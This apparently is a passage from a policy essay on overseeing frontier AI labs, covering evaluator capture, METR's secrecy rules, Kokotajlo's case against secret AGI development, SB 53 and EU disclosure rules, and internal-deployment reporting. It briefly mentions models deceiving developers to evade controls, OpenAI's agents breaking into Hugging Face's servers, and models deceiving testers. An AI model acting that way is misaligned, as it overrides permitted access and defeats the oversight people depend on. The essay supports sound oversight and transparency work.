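Even a large team of examiners can miss serious risks. About 65 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, worked at JPMorgan Chase when its traders lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the regulator, and that the regulator had failed to follow up when other reports showed the traders repeatedly breaking their risk limits. Both failures could occur at an AI lab, where a team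 of six evaluators would have to know which of thousands of internal documents to ask for.

These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often examiners are captured. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides more systematic evidence from US banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. The paper links the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources, but finds no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. An evaluator who feels responsible for a lab's success, perhaps because a less careful rival might overtake it, could be lenient for similar reasons without wanting anything from the company.

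Changing who picks and pays the reviewer can make reviews more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a new system in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

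An equivalent for AI would be a pool of approved evaluators, with someone other than the lab assigning them to models. There are currently too few qualified organisations for this to work well. But if even one other evaluator rechecked a sample of METR's confidential work, the public would have a reason besides METR's integrity to trust that work.

### Reviewers who keep secrets

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest has to keep secrets. METR's rules resemble those of a lab or an intelligence agency. In February, METR (2026) wrote that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and new employees practise answering awkward questions.

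The rules also require staff to base any public comments about labs on public information, and discourage broad claims, such as that no lab is close to having a given ability. This is sensible, because even a denial can reveal what someone knows. But the people best placed to correct a mistaken public debate often can't take part in it. They may also start managing what others believe instead of learning from them, as Ellsberg warned Kissinger.

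METR's secrecy can also split up evidence. Its methods are available fairly widely within the organisation, so a better way of testing one lab's models can spread to the team testing another's, but a worrying fact that a lab has shared in confidence can't spread as easily. Cotra wrote about the November assessment without seeing the unredacted version, although her colleagues had produced it.

No one seems to have tested whether access changes evaluators' judgment, but METR is unusually well placed to do so. Before its next assessment, the whole staff could write down estimates of, for example, how fast a lab's models will improve over the following six months. The team with access would estimate again after seeing the secret evidence, and their colleagues would estimate again after reading only the redacted report. If the two groups gave similar answers, the public would have lost little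 from the redactions on that question. If they differed, the lab's later progress would show whose estimates were closer, and METR would begin to learn whether access had made its evaluators more accurate or only more confident.

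## Publishing more of the evidence

Red teaming and outside review give a few more people access to a lab's confidential information. Publishing that information lets anyone check it without relying on a reviewer's word. But a lab can't take back what it publishes, and criminals and rivals can read it too.

### How publication could correct mistakes

If ten internal reviewers work independently and each has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a risk report, the chance that at least one spots it is about 65%. With a thousand independent outside readers, the chance is 99% even if each has only a 0.5% chance. But outside readers can catch only flaws that show up in the published text, and the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters did not.

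Publishing evidence would also inform the lab's own staff. An employee without clearance for a project can still read the company's website, so a published result could supply the missing fact in a hidden profile.

Outsiders can also repeat a test if the lab publishes its tools, prompts and number of attempts. They may find that better prompts raise a reassuringly low score, or that the test gives odd results on other models. If a lab published numerical forecasts, such as the chance that its next model will cross a threshold, anyone could measure their accuracy later.

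### The argument against secret development

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, made a broader case for openness in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects that the first lab to build AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger successors, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

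A few dozen employees would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of the employees' worries to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with goals nobody intended, run by people who believe it is safe. If they got the goals right, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

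Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did some calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation".

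The physicists were right, so this example also shows that a small group working in secret can answer such a question correctly. But in 1954, weapons scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The test, at Bikini Atoll, released about two and a half times the energy they had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might have missed the error too, but secrecy gave few of them the chance to catch it. AI researchers also have less theory to rely on than either group did because, as Kokotajlo points out, no known laws let them predict what goals a model will acquire from training.

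Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will learn the main facts by spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He proposes that once a model reaches an agreed score on certain benchmarks, the lab should publish its best internal results and a safety case, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. The lab would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, but would not release the weights. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, and that some dangerous people would learn things sooner.

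One commenter on a copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that the disclosures would help other American companies by showing them which research directions work, helping them attract investment and letting them train on the models' answers. These companies probably spy on each other less than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from publication than China would. Another commenter replied that what matters is how a rule binding every lab would affect safety. If a lab spends no more on safety when its rivals are far behind, helping the rivals catch up does less harm. Neither side had evidence about how labs behave when they have a large lead.

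The same critic asked how labs would prevent misuse, given that they don't let academics use versions of their models without the usual refusals. The reply was that labs could monitor the researchers, and that 10,000 people is a small number compared with the public. But 10,000 is still a lot of people to trust with a dangerous model. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously misusing their access, the chance that at least one would do so within the year would be 63%. With 100 people, it would be 1%.

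Others doubted that openness would spread power, since whoever sets the system's goals would still control it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the argument that more critics would improve judgment. Another commenter thought progress was predictable enough that secrecy would hide little. Outsiders can probably guess that labs are working on better memory and longer tasks, but they can't infer from this whether a particular model deceives its testers.

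### What labs must disclose now

The main American rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

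The public gets much less information about internal deployment. The largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may read it, and the state's public records law doesn't apply. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that a late amendment removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Business groups still worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal them from the state. So for the models that outsiders are least able to test, SB 53 mostly gives risk information to a few officials.

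Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident covers only events that have already killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report. From 2027, the state will produce a yearly summary of incidents that does not name the companies.

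New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires disclosures directly to regulators, whereas SB 53 requires publication, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Companies can show compliance with the Act by following the EU's code of practice, which calls for a report on each model and for reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days. The model report describes how the company uses the model, including to develop and test other models. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there is little experience to judge them by.

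*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and says California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. In November 2026, the state government recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing throughout a model's development and use, and more transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law.

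### What to say about internal models

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies in detail what a report on internal deployment should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a list. The reports would also cover models that customers can use, as long as the lab uses those models for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data.

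| Category | What the lab would report | Public version | Kept for regulators and trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models, benchmark scores, share of internal computing used, areas of much greater ability | Summaries, with some facts delayed | Detailed figures on computing |
| Usage | Kinds of task, time spent working without human direction, share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Broad uses, such as coding | Where in the training process models work, and how independently |
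| Safeguards | Protections in place, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | General description and alignment methods | Exact monitoring systems and known weaknesses |
| Governance | Banned uses, behaviours the lab watches for and its planned responses, staff rules, who has access, how often practices are reviewed | General rules | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

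If a lab won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? Where are its internal models much more capable than its public ones? What safeguards do the internal models have? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? Charnock and colleagues also want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

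They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose a lab that did. This seems optimistic, since a lab benefits if regulators think its models are safe, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Some information should go to other labs first. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's, and a private warning gives both companies time to fix the problem. But the public can't tell how much the members share, and labs outside the forum may not get the warnings.

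### The costs of disclosure

The risk that publishing evidence will help attackers depends mostly on how detailed the evidence is. The expert group that advised California before SB 53 thought that labs could safely publish general facts about risks, but should reveal specific vulnerabilities only after warning those who can fix them. A lab could therefore publish how often its monitoring system misses a planted attack without describing the attacks that got through.

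Avoiding helping rivals is harder. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even the news that a lab has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push competitors to do the same. Anthropic redacted METR's report on Anthropic's research speed out of the same fear. Delaying publication would remove much of this risk, since many lab secrets lose their value within months. A lab could publish its redacted passages after a year or two. Outsiders could then score its old judgments, but too late to change the decisions based on them.

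Disclosure can also make reports less honest. Staff who know that critics will read a report may choose vaguer words, and managers may avoid investigations that might produce embarrassing findings. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for instance, was worded more confidently than the private one.

Drug research offers a partial solution. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration. The articles reported positive results for 94% of the published trials, but the agency had judged only 51% of all trials, published or not, to be positive. The researchers could measure this gap because companies had to tell the agency about their trials even if they didn't publish them. AI labs could give a regulator a list of planned safety tests before running them, so that they couldn't hide an unfavourable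 result without the regulator noticing. This wouldn't help with tests that a lab chose not to plan because it feared the results.

### The Moynihan commission

A US government commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan considered a similar trade-off in 1997. It reported that excessive secrecy left policymakers poorly informed and the public unable to debate what the government was doing. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* adds that too much secrecy also endangers important secrets, which the government could protect better if it kept fewer. Officials had made an estimated 3.6 million new decisions to classify information in 1995 alone, and leaking had become almost routine in policy disputes.

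It wanted officials to weigh the benefits of disclosure before classifying anything, and it wanted most secrets to expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them. It also thought agencies were too quick to cite the need to protect "sources and methods", because the public cares more about what officials learned and did than about how spies got the information. Congress never passed the general secrecy law it proposed.

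The commission examined the system closely but didn't show that agencies with fewer secrets lose fewer of them. For labs, its argument is most convincing when applied to what employees say. If nearly everything is confidential, employees have to guard an awkward test result as closely as instructions for making a weapon. A short list of real secrets would make it easier to protect the instructions and discuss the result. The argument is weaker for model weights, which labs protect mainly with technical controls.

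The table applies the commission's test to what labs know, weighing the value of disclosure against the harm. The ratings are rough judgments, and individual cases will differ.

| Information | Value for outside checking | Harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | High, especially with the number of attempts and the tools used | Usually low, but high if the result shows how to do something dangerous |
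| Test methods | High, because others can repeat the test and find its weaknesses | Moderate, because labs could train models to pass and some test questions are dangerous |
| Safeguards | High for how often they fail, moderate for how they work | Low for overall failure rates, high for exact designs |
| Incidents | High, because they reveal problems that nobody tested for | Low once the lab has fixed the flaw, high before then |
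| Training details | Moderate, mainly for judging whether training removed a bad behaviour or hid it | High, because they help rivals and thieves |
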